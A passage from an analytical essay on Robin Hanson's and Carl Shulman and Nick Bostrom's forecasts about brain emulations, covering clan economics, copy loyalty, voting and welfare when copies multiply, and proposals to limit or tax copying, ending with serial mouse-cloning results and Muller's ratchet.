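A lawyer with a one-in-a-hundred talent for surgery needs some other advantage worth a factor of 2.6. Shulman's method of running only peak copies might supply that advantage, since he thought it could multiply output severalfold. But it would help her only if the surgeons didn't use it too, and Hanson expected nearly everyone to use something similar. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he compared an upload who works eight hours and rests 16 with a copy who works eight hours and then ends. The copy needs a third as much hardware for each hour of work. For this reason, he thought most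 workers would be short-lived copies.

The estimate is rough, partly because wages depend on schooling, luck and bargaining as well as talent. Hanson noted that most abilities have more extreme cases than a bell curve allows, which would make the leaders' advantages larger. A more serious problem is that talents overlap. In *The Age of Em* he expected the winners to be smart, gritty and conscientious, and those qualities help in most jobs, so the same few people might come close to the top in many trades.

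Training can also make up for a lack of talent. Hanson wrote in 1994 that if no upload yet knew a well-paid trade, copies would borrow money to learn it. He thought a large family of copies might do badly at creative work because its members would think alike, but that a large number of standardised workers might have an advantage in contract law, especially in building a reputation.

### How far one trained upload can spread

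Hanson told io9 that the wage in each type of job would equal the cost of running the hardware, plus each copy's share of the cost of training, plus an "extra payoff" large enough to get two good uploads to compete for the work.

Suppose hardware costs 10 a day and the loan for training one excellent lawyer costs 1,000 a day to repay.

| Copies sharing the training | Training cost per copy | Hardware and training per copy |
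|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 11.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 10.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 10.01 |

Most of the saving comes while the group is small. Growing from 100 copies to 1,000 saves each copy 9 a day, while growing from 10,000 to 100,000 saves each only 0.09. But the cost per copy never stops falling, so within a single trade the larger group always has a slight advantage.

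Hanson accepted this in an addendum to *Shulman On Superorgs*. He expected training to have a natural efficient scale, at which copies of one intensely trained upload do all the work in some range of tasks. Those copies would agree on values more easily, so they could coordinate a little better. He saw no reason to expect this to produce much more coordination on larger scales.

The range of tasks each template covers depends on how much more a specialist produces. Suppose a lawyer trained only in leases does 5% more lease work than a general contract lawyer. If a day's work is worth about 10, the extra is worth 0.50. If training her separately costs 1,000 a day, it is worthwhile once there is work for more than 2,000 lease lawyers. As the economy grows, jobs therefore split into narrower specialities, each with its own trained template. The templates could all be versions of the same person,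 and they come from different people only if different people have the talent for each job.

The "extra payoff" in Hanson's formula also matters, because if two equally good clans each pay for training and then compete on price, the wage falls to 10 and neither can repay its loan. Anyone thinking of training a second lawyer can foresee this and may decide not to. Customers who want a choice of supplier might have to pay enough to make a second clan worth training. If they don't, each trade could be held by a single clan that keeps its price just low enough to discourage entry. There would still be many clans, each with its own trade.

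### Contracts in place of loyalty

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that property rights, contracts and trade could cheaply deliver most of the gains that Shulman expected from copies willing to die for their group. He pointed out that individual farmers have long faced starvation if their land didn't yield enough food, and that more efficient farmers often outcompeted others. Land could pass to better farmers without any farmer being devoted to a common cause.

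Uploads could also agree to terms before the copy exists. An upload deciding whether to split would accept that the new copy starts with certain resources and that her life ends when she can no longer pay for it. The copy would remember having agreed. Hanson conceded that competition would favour people who accept such deals peacefully, but he thought this required much less selection than producing devotion to a superorganism.

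The deal need not involve deletion. In *The Age of Em*, running an upload at a thousandth of normal speed costs about a thousandth as much, so a clan could retire short-lived workers to a very slow life. The cost per worker is small, but it adds up. A machine that runs a fresh copy every hour produces 24 retirees a day. At a thousandth of normal speed, they would fill a second machine after 42 days. At a millionth, filling it would take 114 years, but the first retiree would experience only an hour in that time. Her retirement would be worth something only if hardware later became much cheaper and nobody switched her off first. Hanson told io9 that the main obstacles to an indefinite retirement were low interest rates and upheavals such as wars and revolutions.

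Hanson added in *Shulman On Superorgs* that even loyal copies would need property rights, since members of other groups might rob or enslave them. Once police and courts exist, he argued, applying the same rules among copies of one person costs little more than exempting those copies.

This directly answers Shulman for cases where uploads do paid work in an orderly market. If contracts can end a copy's life on schedule, loyalty saves only the cost of enforcing those contracts. But even that saving could be decisive. Suppose enforcement takes 3% of output and keeping copies loyal takes 1%. The loyal group can then pay about 2% more for hardware, which is enough to outbid rivals that have nothing to spare.

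Hanson's argument therefore depends on extra loyalty having drawbacks. He reasoned that genetic and cultural evolution have long shaped people to work in strongly loyal teams, so making them still more loyal, like the hive-minded "borg" of *Star Trek*, would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. This is plausible, but he offered no measurements. A group might also avoid this loss by copying someone already unusually willing to sacrifice herself.

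Contracts help least where no court can enforce them, as in much of politics and in war. Hanson agreed that coordination can bring huge gains in war, but replied that people don't necessarily need shared values to coordinate. That doesn't address Shulman's example of a first strike, in which the superorganism would have an advantage even over a perfectly coordinated enemy because it doesn't mind losing most of its members.

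### How much larger would shared values make a group?

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson found a more general argument behind the one about uploads. On this argument, evolution favours superorganisms everywhere because coordination is valuable, shared values make it easier, and values are easy to share. He suspected that Shulman pictured a mind's values as a small file, as easy to install in every part of a large system as in one.

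Hanson objected that successful species and organisations often enforce shared values on small scales but have much less success on large ones. A brain is more united than a family or a species, and a firm is more united than a nation. He also doubted that anyone could separate a large mind's values from the rest of it. As its parts adapted to local conditions, their values might drift apart, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of effort.

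The historical pattern is evidence about minds that nobody could copy. No country has been able to fill every office with the same person, and Shulman considers what would change if one could. The objection about separating values from the rest of the mind does not apply to his proposal, since his paper never mentions a values file. His groups would restore a whole person from a saved state, values included, and delete her before she changed. This has a different drawback, since the group loses what she learned.

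Hanson also observed that people with identical values can still coordinate badly. This does address Shulman's argument, because Shulman had inferred directly from copies' identical motives that they could solve problems of collective action. But a million copies who all want their group to prosper may disagree about how to achieve that, or do the same job twice without knowing it.

Hanson concluded that Shulman had shown at most that organisations of uploads might be somewhat larger than present ones. He gave no calculation, but the earlier example of a firm's coordination costs gives some support. Removing nine-tenths of those costs made the firm's best size ten times larger, so a firm of a million people would grow to ten million, about 0.1% of the present human population. Its coordination costs would have to fall about 8,000-fold for it to include everyone. These figures depend on the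 costs assumed in the example.

Hanson's conclusion also doesn't rule out another route to a united world. Shulman suggested that separate superorganisms could form a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, by enforcing agreements between them. Teams containing copies from every member group would inspect each territory. The teams could send only short, public messages, and would regularly be reset to a saved state so that they carried no military secrets home. The groups would not need to share values. Hanson doesn't discuss this scheme in his reply.

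### The thousand clans of *The Age of Em*

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that he expected between a few hundred and a thousand people to be uploaded, with billions or even trillions of copies in each clan. He thought that number of originals would provide all the variety the economy needed.

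His reasoning begins with wages, almost all of which he expected to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its upkeep once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. Cheap copying then concentrates the work, because an employer who can hire any number of the best candidates does not need the ten-thousandth best. But a thousand is a round number, and *The Age of Em* briefly discusses variations, including a world with many more viable clans and one in which clans break apart.

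A thousand clans could differ in size, and Hanson expected more inequality among suppliers of labour than there is today. If the second-largest clan were half the size of the largest, the third-largest a third the size of the largest, and so on, the largest would have 13% of the population and the top ten would have 39%. One clan could therefore become very powerful without coming close to displacing the rest.

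In *The Age of Em*, each leading clan goes by a single name, such as "John". The clans know one another well and discriminate against less common ones. An employer who has worked with a thousand Johns knows what to expect from the next. This makes life hard for newcomers and makes being common an advantage in itself.

Hanson expected uploads to trust their clans more than people now trust their families or identical twins. Clans would therefore handle investment, wage bargaining, politics and shopping for their members, and would share legal liability. In 1994 he had suggested that the law might hold every copy responsible for what any one of them did, with insurance to spread the fines. Lenders might refuse anyone whose copy had deliberately defaulted, or lend to the whole family. Under such rules, one dishonest member could make a million others lose their credit, so copies would have good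 reason to watch one another.

Clans also buy stakes in the firms that employ their members. These stakes and the clan's reputation give the firm a reason to trust its staff. But this arrangement creates a problem when a manager has to choose between a copy of herself and a better candidate. Hanson thought nepotism would do more harm in clans than it does in families now, and that uploads would need strong policies against it.

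In *The Age of Em*, clans stay united partly by keeping their members apart. They avoid letting members argue or compete with each other, and place only one in each social setting. Most members feel secure in belonging to the clan and put their energy into their own jobs and their teams, where people think in a range of styles. Shulman's copies, by comparison, put the group's aims ahead of their own lives.

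Clans need members who are good at governing copies of themselves, and Hanson expected competition to select for such personalities. He also thought clans might commit to following decision markets, in which people bet on the results of each choice a clan could make. A clan unsure whether to train surgeons could open bets on its future profits with and without them, then choose the option with the higher forecast. He expected clans to form shifting coalitions in the politics of firms and cities, with high costs from lobbying and policy changes.

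### Would copies undercut one another?

The forecast of near-subsistence wages depends on uploads competing for work. Hanson assumed that they "have not organized to avoid competing with each other", in a passage from the book that Bryan Caplan quoted in his 2016 review on Econlib. Yet the clans Hanson describes negotiate wages for their members, which looks like that kind of organisation.

*Boost For Being Best* explains how both can be true. Members of a clan hold to a common wage, while separate clans compete. The best clan can then charge extra for the amount by which it outperforms the second-best. Hanson added that clans whose members could not coordinate would not survive, because they could not cover fixed costs such as training and marketing.

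If hardware costs 10 a day and the best clan has a 3% lead, each member can charge up to 10.30 before customers turn to the runner-up. A million members then collect 300,000 a day above the cost of their hardware. If they bid against one another instead, the wage falls to 10 and nothing remains to pay for training.

Hanson expressed the premium as leisure. The best workers could take about 20 extra minutes off each day and still match the runner-up. If the top two clans agreed on wages and competed only with the third, the first could take 30 minutes and the second 10. He thought the best few would probably coordinate to some extent.

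A reader commenting on *Boost For Being Best* doubted that a clan could stop its members from working for less than an agreed wage. Whenever computing time became available, its owner would auction it, and a copy who preferred a bare existence to death would bid everything she could earn. If even one member were willing to work for less, her copies would form a new clan and remove the premium for everyone. The reader asked what such a copy had to lose by breaking her contract. The clan could keep control by owning its members, but someone would have to decide which copy owned the others and how to stop them from escaping.

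Hanson answered that the clan pays for training and marketing in return for a fraction of each member's wages. A member may make a copy to fill a new job only if the job pays enough to cover that fraction. He wrote that clans without such contracts go bankrupt, so only clans with them remain.

This explains why a clan would want the contract but not how it would make a desperate copy keep it. Bankruptcy can remove clans that fail to enforce their contracts, but it can't give the survivors a way to enforce theirs. One possible method is to control copying instead of wages. A single member who works for 10 takes one job and costs the clan 0.30 a day. She becomes a threat only if she can copy herself freely, since 20 doublings would produce more than a million copies.

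The clan would therefore have to persuade or compel hardware owners not to run unlicensed copies. It would also have to stop thieves, since a stolen copy might be enslaved and made to compete with the original, as Hanson told io9. Shulman had cited the same danger in arguing for superorganisms, whose members would refrain from excess copying without legal enforcement. If courts can't protect a clan's rights to its own members, Hanson's clans also need some of that loyalty.

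Another dispute in the comments was over who would control the premium. A reader asked why a clan's owners would spend it on leisure for the workers. Hanson replied that he had only calculated how much leisure they could afford, and that they could spend the money on something else. He still thought a clan would have reason to spend it on its workers, because member-controlled organisations should work best when the members are so alike. The reader answered that the most efficient clans might not give every member an equal say. If an important new technology appeared, the cheapest response might be to have one member learn it, then switch off the others and copy her. Members with a vote and an ordinary wish to survive would reject that plan. Hanson then agreed that it wasn't obvious how clans would spend any surplus. If the reader is right, competition would push clans toward central control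 and make them more like superorganisms.

Even if its members acted in perfect unison, the best clan could not charge whatever it liked, because acting together lets a clan profit from its lead but does not by itself increase that lead. If its members asked for 10.50 with a lead of only 3%, customers would hire the runner-up.

### Why one clan might not seize the rest

Competition over wages does not protect against a clan that uses force. In 1994, Hanson considered whether uploads might refuse to repay their loans and seize other people's property, and compared this to short people rising up one night to kill the tall. Most societies contain many groups that could take over if they coordinated, he wrote, but such revolts are rare. Short people have tall friends, and they know that blond people might be next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he recommended integrating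 uploads with everyone else.

The mixed teams of *The Age of Em* would provide some of that integration, because an upload's closest colleagues would belong to other clans. But short people have no easy way to organise a revolt, whereas copies with the same memories and motives might each think of the same plan and trust the others to carry it out. They would still risk losing, because a clan with 13% of the population would face the other 87%, all of whom would know its character well.

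### What the view needs

Rivals can limit one another only if at least two comparable groups exist near the start. If a clan doubled every month and its first rival appeared after a year, the clan would already be 4,096 times its original size.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected a broad transition if cheap computers were the last of three required technologies to arrive, and a narrow one if scanning or models of brain cells came last. If computers come last, many people can have scans ready before anyone can afford to run them. Research in 2026 points more toward a narrow transition because, although a human-scale simulation would be very expensive to run, nobody can yet map a human brain or reliably infer how its cells behave. Hanson expected that if cell models came last, the transition would also take people by surprise, which would leave rivals little time to prepare.

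The view also depends on property rights that hold against the largest group. These rights must protect hardware, saved copies and contracts, and whoever enforces them must be willing to act against that group. If the police were all copies of one person, as they might be in Shulman's scenario, they would find their own group the hardest to restrain.

Finally, no group can have an advantage that keeps growing with its size and carries over from one trade to the next. Some advantages of size level off. A clan in *The Age of Em* can coach its members using statistics from the lives of similar copies, but an average over a million lives is only ten times as precise as an average over 10,000. The saving from shared training shrinks in the same way.

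Money might more plausibly help a clan spread from one trade to another. A clan that earned 300,000 a day from contract law could spend it on training surgeons, then use the profits from surgery to enter a third trade. If the loan market worked well, this would give the clan little advantage, because investors would back a more talented surgeon who had no money of her own. But Hanson also expected clans to become units of finance, and a rich clan might prefer to fund its own surgeons even if others were better.

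## The view that law should limit copying

Rivalry between clans may stop any one of them from taking over the economy, but it doesn't protect a government that gives each person a vote and a share of public support. Competition increases the total number of copies, and every copy is an adult who can ask for both.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that many human institutions rely on facts of human biology, such as slow reproduction, that would not hold for digital minds. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a country must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of such minds. This is one of many propositions they offer for discussion.

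The law professor Ryan Calo has posed the same dilemma about conscious machines. People now have both a right to reproduce and a right to vote. In The Boston Globe's *robots need civil rights too* (2017), Calo asked whether every copy should vote if a machine could make 10 million copies of itself a second. In *robot rights rule* (2015), he asked "which right do we take away from this sentient entity", the right to copy or the right to take part in democracy.

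### How quickly copies could win an election

Suppose a country has 100 million human voters and gives one vote each to 1,000 uploads, whose number doubles every month.

| Months | Uploads | Their share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.001% |
| 6 | 64,000 | 0.06% |
| 12 | 4.1 million | 4% |
| 16 | 65.5 million | 40% |
| 17 | 131 million | 57% |

After a year the uploads are still a small minority, but five months later they are the majority. If they vote together, they can decide a close election before then. When humans split 51 to 49, the gap is two million votes, and the uploads exceed that number after 11 months. A clone group that doubled every 25 years would need more than 400 years to outnumber the same electorate.

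If the uploads belong to many clans that disagree, no clan gains control, but humans still lose their majority. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the new majority would control welfare payments and the system of property rights. Rivalry could also speed up the copying. If one clan doubled its numbers before an election, the others would have to double theirs to keep their share of the vote.

The extra voters wouldn't need jobs. At a thousandth of normal speed, an upload's hardware would cost about 0.01 a day instead of 10. A clan with 300,000 a day to spare could support 30 million of these slow voters, each of whom would experience a four-year term as about a day and a half.

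Voting by headcount also gives a united group a reason to make more copies. A group alone in its trade made the most money with only 25 copies, so its power gave it no financial reason to make more. But members who add nothing to the group's income still add votes, which it can use to obtain rules that favour copying. The argument's fourth premise, that power leads to more copying, is therefore more plausible for political power than for economic power.

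### Who votes when copies grow apart?

One remedy is to limit copying and leave the voting system unchanged. Shulman and Bostrom suggest quotas, or a bond that covers a new copy's needs. If a quota let the 1,000 uploads grow by 1% a year, they would take more than 1,100 years to reach 100 million. A bond would slow even a rich group. If each bond had to cover 50 years of hardware, the clan with 300,000 a day to spare could pay for 600 new members a year.

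This remedy works well when copies become different people, because every lawful copy has a full vote and no official has to decide how much she differs from her relatives. The timing of the permits matters, though. The doubling would continue if each new copy received a permit that she could use at once, but if she had to wait 25 years, uploads would multiply no faster than the clone group.

As a second remedy, Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who duplicates herself might have to share her voting power with her duplicates. A commenter proposed a similar rule in *Ideas wanted*, a discussion about democracy among uploads that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute started on the forum Less Wrong. Each split would divide the voter's existing vote, on the assumption that a copy starts with the original's opinions. The 131 million uploads in the example would then have 1,000 votes in total.

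The assumption is reasonable on the day of copying but not 20 years later, when one copy may be a surgeon whose politics have changed. She would have 1/131,072 of a vote because of choices that other people made, most of them before she existed. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007), the economist and his critic, the bioethicist James Hughes, both thought that copies would diverge quickly enough to count mostly as separate people. Hughes made an exception for copies so closely networked that they never develop separate selves.

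How copies share a vote also matters. Suppose Ann splits into Ann and Beth, with half a vote each, and Beth then splits into four people. If a split divides only the vote of the person who splits, Ann keeps her half and the four Beths have an eighth each. If the whole family shares equally, all five have a fifth, and Ann loses more than half her voting power because Beth split.

Hughes wondered about a legislature with two chambers, one based on personalities and the other on bodies. The uploads in the example would control the chamber of bodies but have almost no say in the other, so if every law needed the approval of both, neither side could impose its wishes. Existing law would stand whenever the chambers disagreed, which would favour whoever already liked it. Officials would also have to decide when a copy had become a new personality.

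*Ideas wanted* includes two proposals that would give copies more influence as they diverge. One is a waiting period, like the 18 years that children wait to vote. But another commenter replied that uploads could be designed not to diverge, and that competition would favour those that didn't. An 18-year wait would also only delay the uploads' majority. With enough hardware, they would gain it after about 19 years instead of 17 months. The other proposal is to build a political representative from memories that all citizens contribute, with duplicates removed. New copies would add nothing at first, but would gain influence as they had their own experiences. This would have to wait until people could merge memories.

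As a third remedy, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even if similar minds with a lawful origin kept full rights. This would reduce the incentive to make illegal copies and the harm if somebody did. But the copies themselves have broken no law. After 20 years, an illegal copy may have her own career, friends and opinions, and still be unable to vote because of someone else's crime. Ending the restriction after 20 years would treat her better, but a patient offender would eventually get the votes.

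Commenters in *Ideas wanted* feared that licensing would lead either to a huge class of copies without rights or to an illegal underworld that the government would brutally repress. One proposed instead punishing anyone who made an illegal copy by transferring her property and rights to the copy. Others objected that an upload might not care which of her two selves kept the property and rights, and that if she made 100 copies, each might receive too little to live on.

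Limiting the creation of copies avoids most of these difficulties because it doesn't reduce any existing person's vote. The burden falls on people who want to copy themselves and, if they count, on the copies who never exist.

### A basic income with too many claimants

Suppose a government has $1 trillion a year for a basic income and divides it equally among 100 million people, who get $10,000 each. A human needs $5,000 a year to survive and an upload needs $100. The same 1,000 uploads then start doubling in number every month, and each one claims the income.

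| Uploads | Reached by month | Equal income per person |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $10,000 |
| 100 million | 17 | $5,000 |
| 900 million | 20 | $1,000 |
| 9.9 billion | 24 | $100 |

After month 17, nobody can survive as a human on the payment alone. The payment also funds the copying that reduces it. An upload who receives $10,000 and lives on $100 can buy a year's hardware for 99 copies, who then claim payments of their own. Even one upload willing to live this way could keep making copies until the payment fell to $100, provided somebody could build the hardware fast enough.

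The budget would probably grow, because uploads would add to the economy. But it would have to grow almost as fast as the number of claimants. If it doubled every six months, it would be 16 times larger after two years, and each person would still receive only about $950.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post for the research group Arb Research, objects that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many countries give disabled people benefits that others don't receive, and few people consider this unfair. Similarly, a government could pay humans more because they cost more to keep alive.

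This is a good objection to equal payments, but it does not solve the problem of multiplying claimants. Paying 100 million humans $5,000 each costs $500 billion. The other $500 billion would support five billion uploads at $100 each, but there would be more uploads than that by month 23. Unequal payments would delay the shortage by about six months.

Paying according to need could even work against humans. The government could run 50 uploads for what it costs to keep one human alive for a year. Shulman and Bostrom note that if officials tried to give the same benefit for each payment, they would send most of the money to the minds cheapest to run. They conclude that protecting humans would require favouring them over minds with equal status and greater need, restricting how fast digital minds reproduce, or both. A bond would at least make the creator, rather than the taxpayer, pay for her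 copies.

### Equal status and different rules

A government could avoid these problems by declaring that uploads count for less than humans. Shulman and Bostrom warn that similar claims have justified the oppression of many human groups. They suggest two principles to guard against this:

- **Substrate non-discrimination:** if two beings function in the same way, have the same conscious experience and differ only in what they are made of, they have the same moral status.
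- **Ontogeny non-discrimination:** if two beings function in the same way, have the same conscious experience and differ only in how they came to exist, they have the same moral status.

A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. Under the first principle, a conscious upload who thinks and feels as the original person did matters as much as that person did. The second principle covers both clones and copies of uploads.

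According to the post for Arb Research, the substrate principle is weaker than its name suggests. Someone who believes that only biological brains can be conscious could accept it and still give uploads no rights, because they think an upload would not have the same conscious experience as a human. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a sufficiently accurate brain emulation would be conscious, so they can't use this exception to limit copying.

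Bostrom and Shulman distinguish equal status from identical treatment. A doctor with one life-saving treatment might give it to the younger of two patients, who has more years to gain, without thinking the older patient matters less. Parents may do more for their own children than for other people's. In the same way, the ease of copying an upload may justify different rules about reproduction.

Shulman and Bostrom propose testing such rules by asking whether people would accept them for humans with the same abilities. Suppose anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Some people would make far more babies than they could support, and the welfare system would soon go bankrupt. Society would probably limit use of the machine, even though the babies would matter as much as any others. If so, similar limits on uploads need not imply that uploads matter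 less.

The test supports limits on how fast anyone may reproduce, but not a special ban on copying by uploads. An upload who wanted one copy every 25 years would put no more strain on elections or welfare than a human parent does, and would have much the same claim to be allowed to make it. By the same reasoning, a rule against rapid copying would hardly affect clones.

Taking votes from illegal copies is harder to reconcile with the ontogeny principle. Two uploads could differ only in their origin, yet the one made illegally would lose her vote. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that this would be legal discrimination between beings of equal status, but defend it on practical grounds.

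### Taxing copies instead of forbidding them

In 1994, Hanson advised that politicians who felt they had to act should tax uploads and copies rather than ban them, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. He expected total wealth to grow more slowly with the tax than without it, but faster than in a world without uploads. He also thought that delaying uploads could make the eventual change more sudden and unequal, because better computers would give the first uploads a larger head start.

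A tax and a ban are more alike than this advice suggests. In the earlier wage example, copying stopped at 100 copies, each earning just enough to pay for her hardware. With a tax of 10 a day on each copy, each has to earn 20, so copying stops at 25 and the government collects 250 a day. A legal limit of 25 copies would produce the same wage and population, but the copies would keep the 250. A lower tax of 2.50 would allow 64 copies and raise 160.

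The choice between a tax and a limit therefore affects who gets the money more than how many copies there are. Hanson wanted the money to go to people whose wages had fallen, many of whom would be human. But he acknowledged in a footnote that, if each copy is counted separately, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. He also warned that especially heavy taxes might be unwise, since they would work against the integration he recommended.

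A tax does nothing about voting. The taxed copies could still become a majority and repeal it.

### The dispute over lives that never begin

Hughes called Hanson's forecast a "dismal, elitist utopia" in a 2004 book, and the two argued about it by email in 2006. Hanson protested that he had described what would happen under light regulation, not recommended it. He asked whether Hughes was criticising him for failing to endorse population controls "far more Draconian than those in China today", since only such controls could keep wages far above the cost of hardware.

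Legal limits on copying might have to be severe. In the wage example, a copy could earn 100 a day, ten times the cost of her hardware, only if there were one copy instead of 100.

Hughes accepted population control. He said reproductive rights must be balanced against other rights, and that only existing people have rights. He also wanted labour laws, such as a rule that uploads spend at least 30% of their processing time on their own interests. In the example, this rule would stop copying at 70 copies, who together would do the work of 49 copies without free time. Each would still earn 10 a day. Hughes agreed that such rules would reduce the incentive to make uploads, much as laws against child labour reduced the economic incentive to have children.

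Hanson and Hughes disagreed about whether it matters that a law would prevent some copies from existing. Hanson thought it good to create people whose lives are worth living, so he considered preventing a vast number of them a serious drawback, though not necessarily a decisive one. Hughes wanted the greatest happiness for whoever came to exist, but saw no duty to create anyone. On his view, the 30 copies that his labour law would prevent would lose nothing by never existing.

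Shulman and Bostrom do not rely on Hughes's view, noting that if people had duties only to those who already exist, they would have no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. Their preferred compromise would give 99.99% of resources to digital minds that turn them into well-being very efficiently, and 0.01% to humans. If the future economy were a million times larger than today's, the human share would be 100 times today's entire economy. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans might find this at least 90% as good as having everything. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes them for not explaining the 90% figure, and supposes they mean that extra wealth matters less to people who are already very rich. The compromise would leave room for an enormous number of copies, so their case for limiting copying mainly concerns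 its pace and political effects rather than the size of the final population.

Hanson and Hughes also couldn't agree on whom redistribution should help. A clan might have a million copies who each earn 10 a day and need 10 to live, while a human earns 50 and needs 60. Each copy earns less than the human, but the clan as a whole earns 10 million a day, and only the human can't afford to live. Hughes wanted to transfer money from rich to poor and thought the details could wait. Hanson replied that everything depended on the details. Neither was confident about how to count a clan, though Hanson leaned toward treating copies separately. He also thought humans had a weaker claim to help if they had refused a chance to become uploads and live more cheaply.

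### Would control amount to slavery?

Hanson has since criticised people who want digital minds to remain servile to humans and keep the values of today's human culture. He says this looks a lot like slavery. His separate objection to limits on reproduction is that they would weaken the competition that keeps cultures healthy.

An upload who may not copy herself freely has lost an important liberty, but needing a permit doesn't by itself make her a slave. She can still choose her work, keep her earnings and vote. She would be much closer to slavery if her makers had designed her to obey.

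Shulman and Bostrom come closer to addressing the slavery charge when they discuss how to preserve a compromise after humans become a tiny minority. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it, and ask whether it would be wrong to engineer those wishes. Many people would object to parents who genetically engineered their children to have particular loyalties. Shulman and Bostrom reply that the makers of a digital mind may have no natural default, so they have to choose some set of motives. They add that a mind built with consistent wishes might not suffer the inner conflict that an engineered child could.

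Both replies work better for artificial intelligences than for uploads. By default, an upload has the personality of the person scanned. If her makers changed her loyalties, her old wishes might conflict with the new ones. They could avoid this by choosing to scan people who already supported the compromise, but then they would be deciding the political opinions of the future majority before it existed.

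Limits can also protect the copies themselves. Bostrom and Shulman worry that one unusually compliant person might agree to terrible working conditions and then copy herself into an "enormous exploited underclass", whose members would all consent because she did. They therefore want the law to prevent the creation of minds that wouldn't have good enough lives, even if those minds would approve of being created. Hanson compared poor copies to children whose parents accept a lower standard of living to have them. He didn't think the choice was bad for the copies, because it reflected their own preferences. The comparison is weaker when an employer profits from the choice and has looked for the person most willing to make it.

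### How Shulman can hold both views

Shulman expected self-sacrificing copy groups to dominate an unregulated market, and he also wants regulation. These views are compatible because his forecast describes only what would happen without limits on copying.

The forecast is one reason for the advice. Bostrom and Shulman warn that unregulated evolution may turn out badly, and would in any case replace the values of present governments and electorates with those of whoever reproduces best in the very short run. A united group that wins this competition might treat its own members well but give everyone else no say.

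But if Shulman's forecast is right, his advice is harder to carry out. Laws usually deter people by threatening to punish them personally, and a copy who expects to be deleted within the hour has little to fear from prison. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that penalties might have to target the group's goals or the people who created it. A group with members in many countries might also survive action by any one government. In the voting example, a legislature has less than a year and a half to pass a limit before it needs the support of the uploads it wants to restrict.

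## Whether copies stay faithful to the original

A law limiting copying would be less necessary if copies diverged from the original anyway. The argument about copy groups assumes that copies share aims and act together, so they have to stay reasonably similar to the original person. Clones can differ because cloning damages DNA, and uploads can differ because they keep learning after they are copied.

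### Fifty-eight generations from one mouse

In 2005 a team led by Teruhiko Wakayama, the biologist who had produced the first cloned mouse, cloned one female mouse. About three months later, when the clones had grown up, the team cloned them. It went on to clone each new generation every three or four months for most of the next 20 years.

RIKEN, the institute where Wakayama then worked, announced the first results in *Researchers succeed in making generations of mouse clones* (2013). After 25 rounds of cloning had produced 581 mice, the clones were healthy and lived a normal lifespan, and RIKEN said its method could continue "indefinitely".

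The serial mouse-cloning experiment ended at generation 58. The University of Yamanashi's *クローン動物からクローンを作ることには限界が！* (2026), a press release for a paper in *Nature Communications*, reports that the success rate rose unevenly from 7.4% in the first generation to 15.5% in generation 26, then fell to 0.6% in generation 58, whose pups all died within days. These rates count births per cloned embryo placed in a surrogate, as Tomma explains in *This is what happened when a scientist made a clone* (2026), so they exclude the many embryos that were never transferred. De Novo's *What happens when you clone mice for 20 years straight?*, a blog post about the paper, puts the total at 30,947 attempts for 1,206 mice, or about 26 attempts per mouse.

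Until the last generation, the clones looked normal and lived as long as other mice, so the team saw no warning in their health. Wakayama told Reuters that the 2013 conclusion was incorrect and that the team had reached it without examining the clones' genetic sequences.

The team later sequenced ten clones from different generations and compared them with mice that had mated naturally for 60 generations. New mutations arose three to four times as often in the clones. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Serial mice cloning cannot be sustained indefinitely*, the geneticist Lluís Montoliu gives an average of 70 point mutations (changes at a single position in the DNA) and 1.5 larger alterations per cloned generation. De Novo reports over 3,400 single-letter changes by generation 57 (about 60 per generation), compared with 752 after 62 generations of natural breeding.

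Those totals work out at nearly five to one per generation, a bigger difference than in the mutation rates. This is probably because a clone passes on all of its new mutations, while a mouse that breeds normally passes on only half of its genes to each pup, so some new mutations disappear by chance.

The larger changes did more harm. By generation 45, pieces of chromosomes 7 and 9 had swapped places, and by generation 57 so had pieces of chromosomes 12 and 16. Between generations 25 and 45, the line also lost one of its two X chromosomes. A female mouse can live with a single X, but all her clones will lack the second one too.

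The mice survived their mutations because they had two copies of most genes, and most of the mutations damaged only one copy. By generation 57, some harmful mutations affected both copies of a gene. The team believes that by generation 58 the damage was too great for a mouse to survive.

To test the clones' fertility, the team mated them with ordinary males. Clones from the first 20 generations had about ten pups per litter, which is normal, but those from generation 50 onward had only a few. When those pups mated with one another, litters returned almost to normal size. Their offspring also had normal placentas, according to Nature Asia's *Genetics* (2026), whereas clones in every generation had abnormal ones.

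The University of Yamanashi attributes the small litters to harmful mutations affecting both copies of a gene in the pups. This is puzzling, because a healthy father gives each pup a working copy of nearly every gene. The rearranged chromosomes may explain more, since an egg can receive only one of two chromosomes that swapped segments and so lack some genes.

### Muller's ratchet

The geneticist Hermann Muller had predicted this kind of decline. In a clonal line, a daughter has all of her mother's harmful mutations plus any new ones. If the last members without a harmful mutation die childless, the line will almost never produce another such member, because a new mutation would have to reverse an old one exactly. The healthiest remaining members then have one harmful mutation each, and in later generations the healthiest will have two. Biologists call this Muller's ratchet, after the toothed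 wheel that turns in only one direction.

Sex lets a population reverse the buildup of harmful mutations. If a mother and father each carry one copy of a harmful mutation, in different genes, each has a one in two chance of passing it on to a given child. On average, one child in four inherits neither mutation.

Natural selection can slow the ratchet even without sex, provided the population is large. Suppose each newborn has on average U new harmful mutations, and each mutation reduces the number of surviving offspring by a fraction s. In a clonal population of N, a standard model puts the number of members with no harmful mutations at about

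N × e^(−U/s).

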